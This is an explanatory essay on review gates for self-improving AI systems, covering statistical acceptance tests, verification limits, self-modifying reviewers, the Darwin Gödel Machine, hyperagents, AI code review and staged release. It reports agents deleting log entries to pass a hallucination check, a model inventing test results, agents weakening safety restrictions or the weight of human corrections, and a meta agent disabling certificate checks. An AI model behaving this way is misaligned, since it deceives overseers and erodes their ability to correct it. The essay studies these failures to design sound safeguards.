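Wu and colleagues tested several gates on a program that estimates the areas under curves. The system could change only one setting, which controls how finely the program divides each curve. The score was the share of 36 problems that the program solved to within a thousandth. The researchers could calculate the true score for every setting, so they knew which acceptances were mistakes. They ran 2,000 simulated trajectories of 40 rounds each, with these average results:

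| Gate | Runs with a non-improving change | Final score | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight problems only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the shrinking allowance | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

With screening alone, 76.5% of runs included a change that lowered the score. The shrinking allowance did no better than a plain 5% test and used slightly more resources. Almost all the benefit came from confirming each change on fresh data. When the researchers required answers accurate to within a ten-thousandth, even screening alone made no mistakes, so the extra testing brought no benefit.

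The budget made more difference in another set of simulations, where 30% of the proposals had no effect. Depending on the setting, the plain 5% test accepted a non-improving change in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, while the shrinking allowance did so in 0.15% to 0.20%. The plain test's failure rate was far below 87% because most proposals were not useless, screening removed most of the useless ones, and the test erred less often than its limit allowed.

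Nearly all the mistakes the budget prevented involved accepting changes with no effect. Even the plain test accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000. The budget also blocked useful changes, especially small ones. It cut the number of useful changes accepted per run from 5.4 to 5.0 when the largest available gain was 0.25 (with individual test results scored +1 or −1), and from 1.3 to 0.3 when the largest gain was 0.10.

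Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier, though for only two attempts. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than the current version on 25,000 random draws from the confirmation images, and the gate accepted it. The second scored 0.4 points higher in development but 0.02 points lower in confirmation, so the gate rejected it. A loop that kept whatever scored higher in development would have accepted both.

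These results partly support ZayxShawn's preference for a separate limit on each change. A budget for the whole run adds little when the run lasts 40 rounds and the test is cautious. The case for one is stronger when a system makes thousands of mostly useless proposals, or when a single false acceptance would do serious harm.

### Why small steps need more evidence

A smaller allowance requires more data, and so does a smaller improvement. For one standard test, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of comparisons is enough:

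$$n = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the true gain and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing it. If the gate should accept a real improvement at least 80% of the time, the formula gives approximately:

| Attempt | Allowance | Comparisons for a 10-point gain | Comparisons for a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,030 | 203,000 |
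| 10 | 0.045% | 3,270 | 327,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4,540 | 454,000 |

The allowance shrinks by a factor of about 5,000 between the first attempt and the hundredth, but the number of comparisons a test needs only slightly more than doubles. The size of the gain matters far more, because the number of comparisons rises with the inverse square of the gain, as it did for the non-inferiority margin. A gain one-tenth the size needs 100 times as many comparisons.

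Suppose a system has found a change worth ten percentage points, and a small-step rule requires it to submit that change as ten parts worth one point each. Testing the whole change takes about 2,000 comparisons. Testing the ten parts takes about 2.8 million, or 1,400 times as many, because each test needs 100 times the data, there are ten tests, and later tests get smaller shares of the error budget. If each part has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all ten pass at the first attempt is about 11%.

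Some small changes take fewer questions to test than an inverse-square rule implies. If a change corrects a few answers and breaks none, ZayxShawn's betting test needs eight wins at a 5% allowance, however rare those wins are. A change that corrects one answer in ten would therefore need about 80 questions, and one that corrects one in a hundred would need about 800, a tenfold increase rather than a hundredfold one. But many changes also break some answers, and the extra noise pushes the number of questions back towards the inverse square of the improvement.

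Small steps therefore make changes easier for people to read but make their effects harder to confirm with a test. A gate could have people read ten small diffs separately and then run a single statistical test on the combined version, which would use only one allowance. That test could miss a harmful change combined with nine useful ones, so somebody would still have to read the individual diffs.

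### Scrivens's limit on imperfect tests

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate that relies on imperfect tests can keep total risk finite while the system goes on improving forever. This requires two conditions:

$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_n T_n = \infty$$

where $\delta_n$ is the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step $n$, and $T_n$ is the chance that it accepts a safe one. If the sum of the $\delta_n$ is infinite, the risk keeps accumulating. If the sum of the $T_n$ is finite, the system eventually stops improving.

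The two conditions conflict when some unsafe changes look like safe ones to the gate. A threshold strict enough to reject nearly all the unsafe changes then rejects nearly all the safe ones too. Scrivens expresses this as

$$T_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how much the two groups overlap, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 (it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the sample-size formula). If $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ greater than 1, then $T_n$ also falls fast enough for its sum to be finite. Under the theorem's assumptions, a gate with such a schedule can't meet both conditions.

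A worked example shows how severe the limit can be. Suppose the gate sees one number for each change. The numbers for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart, which Scrivens calls a separation of 1. The best possible threshold then performs as follows:

| Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 9% |
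| 1 in a million | 0.0087% |

Over a million steps with a total risk budget of 1, the best policy is to spread the budget evenly, which allows a false acceptance rate of one in a million at each step. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept only about 87 of them. A budget of 1 is generous, because the gate would accept one unsafe change on average if every proposal were unsafe. With a budget of 0.05, it would accept about eight safe changes.

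The result depends most on the assumption that the gate never gets better evidence. When the overlap comes from random noise in the test, more data reduces it, and the separation grows with the square root of the number of questions. With 36 times as many questions, the separation in this example would rise from 1 to 6, and the ceiling would rise from 87 to about 894,000. More data of the same kind would not help detect an unsafe change that behaves exactly like a safe one on every question in the test.

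In a related result, Wu and colleagues prove that a gate with a finite error budget will accept only finitely many changes if there is a suitable fixed limit on how strong the evidence from each attempt can be. But for their simulated tests, the theorem's upper bound on the expected number of acceptances is more than 150 digits long, so it has no practical effect. The theorem may not apply to a gate that gathers more evidence over time.

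A critic could also object that Scrivens counts accepted changes, not how much they improve the system. Eighty-seven acceptances from a million proposals might be enough for a laboratory if each is a large improvement, but too few if each is tiny. The limit therefore restricts systems that must take small steps the most. The theory also assumes that changes vary continuously, as weights do, so it doesn't apply directly to edits to code or prompts. Scrivens acknowledges that some very slowly shrinking allowances may satisfy both conditions over an infinite run, although the ceiling for any fixed number of steps remains.

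### Replacing the test with a proof

Scrivens's way around the limit is to prove that a whole region of possible versions is safe. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least a distance $m$ from every obstacle, and changing the controller's weights by a distance $d$ can move the robot's path by no more than $L \times d$. Every controller within a distance

$$r = m/L$$

of the original must then avoid the obstacles too. The gate only has to measure how far the weights have moved.

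The constant $L$ gives the kind of Lipschitz bound that premise 1 needs. Because the gate measures distance from the verified version, not the latest one, a series of small steps can't leave the safe region unnoticed. When the system reaches the edge of that region, someone has to verify a new starting point.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tried this on a simulated robot with 240 weights. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. However, the region was small, and optimising within it improved performance by only about 3%. Scrivens also reports that 18 trained classifiers failed the two conditions, but most had a roughly constant false acceptance rate. A constant rate automatically fails the finite-risk condition, so these failures add little support to the theorem.

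Scrivens tested the method on the language model GPT-2, using a LoRA adapter with 147,456 trainable parameters. Scrivens counted the model as safe if its perplexity stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the chosen region met this standard, while 8 of 100 outside it failed.

This is weak evidence of safety. A model can become more willing to help with a crime while predicting ordinary text just as well. Fifty successes out of 50 are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Training pushes the weights in chosen directions, not random ones. Scrivens estimated $L$ by experiment and added a safety factor, so nobody has proved that the region is safe. A bound calculated from the model's structure would leave room for only about 3.5 training steps before the next verification.

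Scrivens has proved bounds for controllers with up to 17,408 weights. A later test on a model with 7.6 billion weights again relied on estimates and found no violations over 200 steps. But when Scrivens replaced the simple safety check with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, the stricter check caught 20 violations that the simple one had missed. Scrivens acknowledges that the experiment tests the mechanism, not whether the safety check is adequate.

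### Two later designs

Two systems from 2026 combine an error budget with agents that edit their own harnesses. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, keeps the language model fixed and tests each harness edit by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. The allowance at attempt $k$ is

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{3.39\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the total budget. Using 2 in place of 3.39 might look reasonable, but it would overspend the budget by a factor of 1.69, turning a nominal 5% into about 8.5%. This allowance falls more slowly than the one in the Statistical Gödel Machine. At the thousandth attempt it is about six times as large, which makes late improvements easier to accept.

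Sengupta's rule can also allow a small loss. It accepts an edit if the lower end of the estimated range for the gain is above $-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. Any tolerance above zero works like a non-inferiority margin, so losses from accepted edits can add up even if the error budget is met.

Sengupta left this gate out of the full experiments because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system. In a separate run, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent was effectively the same as the control. The agent solved 36 of 52 software problems and the control solved 29. Sengupta attributes this seven-problem difference to chance, but it is larger than the five-problem gain that the paper credits to the full system. Sengupta also does not prove that the combined design is safe when an agent generates the data that its own gate uses.

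*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more complete theory, called Safe Harness in an earlier version of the paper. Its gate requires a new version of the agent to improve enough on tasks the agent used to fail, and limits how much performance can change on tasks it already handled. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and the gate allows an average change of five percentage points on the other 80%. Those changes could lower the overall score by up to four points, so gains on the failed tasks must add more than four points, plus an allowance for measurement error.

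If the chances of error at each step add up to no more than a fixed budget, such as 5%, then with 95% probability the final version is better than the first by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. As in the Statistical Gödel Machine, the steps don't have to be independent.

This rule stops working as the agent gets better. An agent that fails only 4% of its tasks can gain at most four points, but a five-point change on the other 96% could lose it 4.8 points. The gate would therefore reject every change, even harmless ones. Cai and colleagues avoid this by measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst, though smaller gains still take more testing to confirm.

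Their experiment shows that a strict gate can miss many useful changes. They generated 288 attempted harness changes for an agent that solves data-science programming problems. When they ran the resulting versions repeatedly on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the improvement target, depending on how the system had produced them, but the gate had accepted only two.

Some of the apparent improvements were probably luck, but further testing confirmed that one rejected change had raised overall performance on those tasks by at least 5.5 percentage points. The original test had estimated its contribution on failed tasks at 14.6 points. But with only 48 test tasks, the estimate's range extended down to 3.8 points, below the required 5.

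### The guarantees cover only the declared score

These statistical guarantees apply only to the score chosen in advance. If that score is the share of programming tasks solved, an agent could become more deceptive with every update and still pass every test correctly. None of those updates would count as a false acceptance, so they wouldn't use up any of the error budget.

Harness edits can create this problem directly. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its harness, or get the answers during an evaluation without doing the task. Either change could raise the score. The paper's safeguards are in parts the agent can't modify.

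An average score can also hide rare disasters. A change that raises the success rate by one percentage point could pass even if it made the agent delete a user's files once in every 10,000 tasks. Cai and colleagues say their guarantees cover expected reward and average changes in performance, and Wu and colleagues say their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

A gate can test several behaviours separately, such as the eight that EMERGE measures. Requiring a change to pass every test doesn't use more of the error budget, because a change that makes one behaviour unacceptable must still pass the test for that behaviour. But good changes pass less often. If each of eight independent tests passes a good change 80% of the time, all eight pass it only 17% of the time.

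Most useful changes will leave safety behaviours such as refusals unchanged, so the gate can't require an improvement in them. It has to allow a small margin of loss, and small losses can add up over many changes, so each new version should be compared with a fixed older version on those behaviours.

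## When the system can change its own reviewer or test

Comparing each new version with a fixed older one helps only if the standard used to judge them also stays fixed. Premise 5 is that the reviewer and the test don't change. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) contains a thought experiment about a reviewer who changes.

### Gandhi and the pills

Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The next offer is $1 million for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

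The original Gandhi might decide that five pills are safe and a sixth is not. But after five pills he has only 95% of his original reluctance to murder, and he cares a little less about losing more of it. Alexander supposes that each version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming up to five points more murderous, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop at 95%, but once he gets there he plans to stop at 90%, and so on, until he is killing everyone in sight.

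The essay's solution is a Schelling fence, an arbitrary point that becomes a firm dividing line because someone committed to it in advance. Gandhi could give a friend his most valued possessions, with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. At 95%, Gandhi would like to move the fence to 90%, but he no longer controls the possessions.

One objection is that the fence is arbitrary, as Tenenbaum and Raffman said of the self-torturer's stopping point. Alexander accepts this but thinks some limits are easier to keep than others. For example, someone who wants to stop playing a computer game will find it easier to keep to a limit of midnight than one of 12:10.

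People can also easily exaggerate how often slopes are slippery. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without much worry that other unpopular opinions will be banned next. Tradition may have made this exception to free speech a new stopping point.

The slide also depends on each Gandhi not foreseeing what the next will do. Suppose every Gandhi can predict his successors, and takes a pill only if they will stop within five points of his own level. Anyone at 5% or below will go all the way to 0%. The man at 6% therefore refuses, because one more pill would lead to a six-point fall. Anyone between 7% and 11% can take pills, knowing that the man at 6% will stop. The men at 12% and every higher multiple of six refuse for the same reason. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills and stops at 96% without any fence.

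Few review gates can predict which changes their own later versions would accept. Most only compare the proposed version with an existing one.

### Why an old reference version isn't enough

The self-torturer's judgement stays the same while his pain increases, so at the top setting he could still recognise that the series had gone wrong. A Gandhi who has taken all the pills would see no problem, because the pills have changed his judgement. Comparing the latest version of the system with the original exposes drift, but this helps little if the latest reviewer makes the comparison.

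| | Compared with the latest version | Compared with the original version |
|---|---|---|
| **Original reviewer** | Small losses can add up unnoticed | The total loss is visible |
| **Latest reviewer** | Small losses can add up, and may no longer count as losses | The total change is visible but may look acceptable |

Automated tests can change in the same way. Suppose a gate requires an agent to pass 90% of 100 tests, and the agent passes 80. If an increment deletes 12 of the tests it fails, the agent passes 80 out of 88, or 91%. The agent's behaviour has not changed, so this increment would count as small even under a definition based on measured behaviour.

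*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) divides legal argument into layers. Rules influence decisions, theories influence the choice of rules, and broader research programmes influence the choice of theories. In a self-modifying system, accepting an increment is a single decision, but lowering the pass mark from 90% to 80% changes a rule, which affects every later decision. A gate should therefore treat this edit as a major change even though it alters only one character.

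One step can also make the next easier without changing anyone's mind, as Volokh (2003) describes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. For example, if a team lets an agent edit test files to correct spelling mistakes, the agent needs no further permission to delete a test.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine takes the opposite approach to small steps. It can make a change of any size to itself, including to its own reviewer, but only after proving that the change is useful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a design that works like this:

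1. The machine starts with a program for doing its task, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms, which are statements it takes as given. The axioms describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function, which measures success. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
2. The proof searcher generates pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that the rewrite is useful.
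3. It continues until it finds a valid proof that rewriting the code now would give more expected utility than leaving it alone.
4. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

If $U$ is the utility, the acceptance rule is

$$E[U \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[U \mid \text{keep the current code}]$$

where $E$ means the expected value. Keeping the current code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting isn't worthwhile. For this reason Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the way the machine first searches for proofs.

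The old proof searcher must approve the new one, using the old axioms and the old utility function. Gandhi lacks this protection. A Gödel machine with his original values would count the eventual murders against the first pill, if its axioms let it predict them.

If a self-modifying machine must prove that a change helps before adopting it, it can't use improvements that it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Most practical changes can't be proved to help. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another, and nobody can prove from axioms which will happen.

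The proof also protects only what the utility function measures. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the machine's total reward rises by 3 whenever two bits of its input are both 1. If the machine could prove that tampering with a sensor would set both bits to 1 more often than doing its job would, it would have a valid proof in favour of tampering.

### The problem of proving a successor trustworthy

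Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found a further difficulty when an agent has to approve a successor that will make its own decisions. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is good. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it must prove in advance that whatever the successor proves will be true:

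$$\mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi) \rightarrow \varphi$$

This means "if $T$ proves the statement $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". By Löb's theorem, a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove this only for statements it can already prove. For example, if $\varphi$ is the false statement "0 = 1", the formula means that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, so $T$ is consistent. Gödel had already shown that $T$ can't prove its own consistency.

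The agent therefore can't give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does, but it can approve one that uses a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system add the assumption that everything the previous system proves is true. An agent that uses $T_{10}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_9$, which can approve one that uses $T_8$. After ten generations, the successor uses $T_0$ and can't approve another agent like itself. Each generation can prove less than the one before, even though every approval is correct.

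The difficulty arises when a system hands over the authority to approve changes, not when it checks them one at a time. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine whose assistant reports that it has proved something. The machine can't act on the report alone, even though it knows the assistant reasons the same way it does, but it can ask for the proof and check every line. Similarly, a gate that examines each increment can avoid the problem until an increment replaces the gate.

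Weaver suggests, among other things, letting the second agent think but not act. In a self-modifying system, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite, which amounts to giving it a protected layer.

Other replies are attempts to remove the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves gave two ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. Weaver thought that both were clever but that they used unusual mathematical devices.

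Weaver's alternative adds the concept of assertibility. A statement is assertible if someone has a perfect justification for asserting it. A system can prove that all its theorems are assertible without proving that everything assertible is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The machine may then act on assertible statements. This solves the problem of the assistant, but for successors that act on their own, Weaver also needs an unusual series of conditions that counts down forever from an unspecified number.

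*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in several standard logics of knowledge and belief when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two new logics that avoid it.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the problem entirely. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper's terms, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't modify that self given the chance, and a property "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. Gandhi's reluctance to murder doesn't tile, because the money he is offered gives him a motive to reduce it.

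They sketch proofs that some idealised agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. In one proof, the agent chooses its whole plan at the start, so it never has to trust a later decision. In another, the agent decides step by step, but the proof relies on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Even a stronger result would show only that an agent's properties persist, and those could include harmful aims.

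This work explains why proof alone doesn't settle who should review the reviewer. It has little direct bearing on current self-modifying agents, which mostly accept changes based on test results.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing, as the Statistical Gödel Machine also does. Their system keeps an archive of programming agents, starting with one, and repeats four steps:

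1. **Select a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of selection.
2. **Edit it.** The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds the feature to a copy of its code.
3. **Test the new agent.** On SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, the new agent tries 10 tasks. If it shows that it can edit code, it tries another 50. The strongest agents go on to 200 in total.
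4. **Archive it.** The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Newer systems have passed those scores, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

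Accepting only improvements can block later gains. In the archive, the line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench included two that scored lower than their parents. A gate that rejected every drop in score would have cut off that line. Adding an agent to the archive didn't release it to users, since all the agents ran in sandboxes, isolated from other systems. A gate can therefore admit versions for experiments that it wouldn't approve for people to use.

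The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept these rules fixed because their computing budget was limited, not for safety, and they suggest that future versions could edit them too.

In a separate run, the researchers scored agents on how well they avoided falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the log entries that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Such cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code.

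In this case the checking code was hidden and remained unchanged, but the agent changed the evidence it checked. A protected layer therefore has to cover both the test and the logs and data it reads. The edit might also have looked harmless to a human reviewer, because it was short and its comments described it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying.

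Several later systems build on this design. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Rating reviewers this way could help with safety, because a bad change to a reviewer does harm through the changes that later versions accept.

### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure turns an agent's test results into instructions for its next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system edit that procedure as well. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite the task agent and itself.

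Hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. They also got better at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, where earlier systems had struggled unless people customised them. They added useful features such as lasting memory and performance tracking. After the researchers moved them from those two tasks to grading solutions to difficult maths problems, hyperagents could still improve agents effectively, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The researchers say these results don't yet establish that improvement can speed itself up.

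The main experiments kept evaluation and parent selection fixed, though a preliminary experiment let the system change how it selected parents. Zhang and colleagues say a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change both.

Changing how a system proposes increments affects a review gate differently from changing how the gate judges them. If only the proposals change, each increment must still pass the same gate before it reaches the running system. But a system that gets better at proposing increments may find more ways to exploit the gate's weaknesses, so a test that was adequate for one version may be too easy for a later version to cheat.

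The gate can also be faulty from the start. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave hyperagents a contaminated benchmark. Some tasks used self-signed certificates, which a website issues to itself rather than getting from a recognised authority. The meta agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

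A test that nobody can change would have kept rewarding that mistake. Correcting the test was not enough, because the system had already stored what it had learned. After fixing a faulty test, a team also has to re-examine the increments that passed it.

### AI reviewers for AI-written code

Kerner reports that 47% of respondents to a vendor-sponsored LeadDev survey said their companies already have AI agents review the code that those agents wrote. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe.

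In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it into the main program. But 58% said they understand what the code is for without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Three-quarters always or usually have a person check the problems that an AI reviewer reports. This catches false alarms, but not faults that the AI reviewer missed.

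A reviewer built on the same model as the author may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI author puts a fault in 10% of its changes, and an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults in general. If the reviewer also misses 20% of this author's faults, 2% of all changes get through with a fault. If it misses 80% of them because it shares the author's misunderstandings, 8% get through. The reviewer's average miss rate doesn't show which case applies.

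There is some evidence that models assess their own work unreliably. In long sessions, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that powered the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes invented results for tests it had never run. In one log that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, then explained why such a short time was to be expected. A reviewer who read only that account would have thought the code was well tested. Pu and colleagues also cite research on a self-improving system in which the scores used to accept changes rose while an outside measure of correctness fell.

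Neither finding shows how often two copies of a model miss the same fault. A company could measure this by testing its AI reviewer on faults from the model that writes its code and on faults from people or different models. If the reviewer caught a much smaller share of the coding model's faults, a clean review of that model's code would deserve less trust.

Updating the model adds a version of Gandhi's problem, because the update can change the reviewer along with the author. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the merged code, and an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change. If a company moves both roles to a new model on the same day, any new weakness may appear in both. Running the old reviewer alongside the new one for a while would show where their judgements differ, although the old one may not understand everything the new author writes.

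Paul Nashawaty, an analyst quoted by Kerner, thinks AI can help with review but wouldn't rely on the agent that wrote the code as the "final validator". Having another company's model review the code is a partial solution, since the two models may share much of their training text. Programs that run the code and measure what it does are more independent, as long as the agent that wrote the code can't alter them.

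### Protecting the reviewer and changing it safely

Zhang and colleagues suggest creating a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest but that the system can't modify. Judging by the failures above, this protected layer should include:

- the tests, the answers and the pass marks
- the logs and other data that the tests read
- the instructions and model version of any AI reviewer
- the permissions that determine who can change any of these.

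Access controls should enforce these limits, because a written rule is not enough. The agent that removed the log entries did so despite clear instructions not to. Having a program outside the agent record which tools ran is also safer, since the agent can then cheat only by breaking into that program. Hiding the checking code from the agent may reduce cheating further, as long as human reviewers can still read it.

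A protected layer can't stay frozen forever, because tests contain mistakes and become out of date. Pu and colleagues argue that changes to a system's behavioural requirements need authorisation, and that a new improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier checks. One practical rule is that no increment may change both the system and its evaluator. Whoever approves a new test should also see how the old and new versions of the system score on the old and new tests. If someone claimed that the agent in the earlier example had improved, the comparison would look like this:

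| | Old test (100 questions) | New test (88 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of the agent | 80% | 91% |
| New version of the agent | 80% | 91% |

The agent's score is the same in both rows, so the apparent gain came entirely from the easier test.

Changes to the improvement procedure need a longer trial because their effects appear only in later versions. Pu and colleagues recommend running the old and new procedures from the same starting point with the same budget. Judging the versions each one produces with the same outside tests then shows what the new procedure changed.

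A system that behaves well now may not remain correctable. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, imagine an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, but edits itself to give the corrections less and less weight. If each edit cut that weight by a tenth, corrections would have 12% of their original weight after 20 edits. In a small artificial experiment, they found that a system's visible competence could stay nearly the same while corrections lost their effect.

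Proposed safeguards include passing each update through two gates, reserving some of a system's capacity for future corrections, and giving an external mechanism control over which edits take effect. One of the gates could give each new version the same set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes, including in situations that the corrections didn't mention. It should compare the result with the original version's, because a small loss of responsiveness at each update would otherwise go unnoticed.

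People can weaken a gate too, as Meta's staff did when they loosened RADAR's risk threshold. Before approving such a change, a company could apply the proposed rule to increments that the original gate rejected. If the new rule would accept 300 of the last 1,000 rejected increments, someone should read a sample of those 300 before the company approves the change.

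## Waiting between steps: staged release, rollback and pauses at AI laboratories

Even honest reviewers using fixed tests will accept some harmful increments. Premise 6 is that this harm appears early enough to undo. Software companies try to ensure this by releasing a change to a few users first and waiting before releasing it more widely. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a waiting period between models, and OpenAI proposed a series of limits on how capable models may become.

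### How staged release works

Staged release means giving a change to a small share of users or machines first and widening only if nothing goes wrong. A typical release has these steps:

1. The team gives the new version to about 1% of users, chosen at random, and leaves the rest on the old one.
2. Monitoring programs compare the two groups on measures chosen in advance, such as crashes and response times.
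3. The team waits until the new version has handled a set number of sessions, or for a set time.
4. If the groups look alike, the team widens the release to 10% of users, then half, then everyone, with a new comparison each time.
5. If the new version does worse at any stage, the team stops and returns the affected users to the old one.

How much a trial can detect depends mainly on its size. If a fault affects a share $p$ of sessions, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ sessions is

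$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A fault that affects one session in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 sessions and a 95% chance in a trial of 30,000. In general, a team needs roughly $3/p$ sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs with probability $p$ per session. On a service with a million sessions a day, the one-in-10,000 fault would affect about 100 sessions on the first day of a full release, but only about three during the 30,000-session trial.

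The fault also has to be noticeable. A crash is obvious, but a slight rise in an agent's failure rate is not. If the old version fails 2% of its tasks and the new one 2.5%, a team needs about 14,000 sessions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual sample-size formula.

Adding sessions to a trial doesn't reveal faults that take time to appear. A program that slowly fills a disk may run well for a month, however many users try it in the first hour. Other faults appear only when everyone has the change or when an attacker triggers them. For example, a trial would not have shown the XZ Utils backdoor in use, because only its creators could use it.

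Staged release slows a system down, unlike a limit on diff size. If each trial lasts three days and a team runs one at a time, 100 increments take 300 days. The team could start ten trials a day, but then 30 unproven increments would be running at once, and it would be harder to tell which one had caused a fault.

### Two small changes that reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. Before July 2024, it released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent small configuration files describing new kinds of attack to every machine at once. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

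CrowdStrike's root cause analysis traces the fault to February, when the company added a type of detection rule with 21 input fields. The code that fed those rules supplied only 20 values. The early rules accepted anything in the last field, so nothing went wrong until the July file, which was the first to check it. Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had passed the file because it was also written for 21 values.

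The fault had therefore been present for almost five months before a second change triggered it. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, the company trusted the new rule partly because earlier rules of the same type had worked. Yet even a tiny trial would have exposed the fault, since the file crashed computers as soon as they used it. CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing these files in stages, gave customers more control over when they receive them, and added checks on the number of inputs.

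Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. According to the company's report, its engineers changed the permissions on a database. A program that built a list of signals for spotting automated visitors from this database then began to collect duplicate entries. The list grew past the limit of 200 that Cloudflare's traffic software could handle, the software failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. Most traffic was flowing normally about three hours later, after engineers had stopped the new lists and restored an old one.

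Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but every five minutes the program built a new list and sent it to the whole network. Lists built from updated parts of the database were faulty and the others were fine, so the network kept failing and recovering. The engineers at first suspected an attack.

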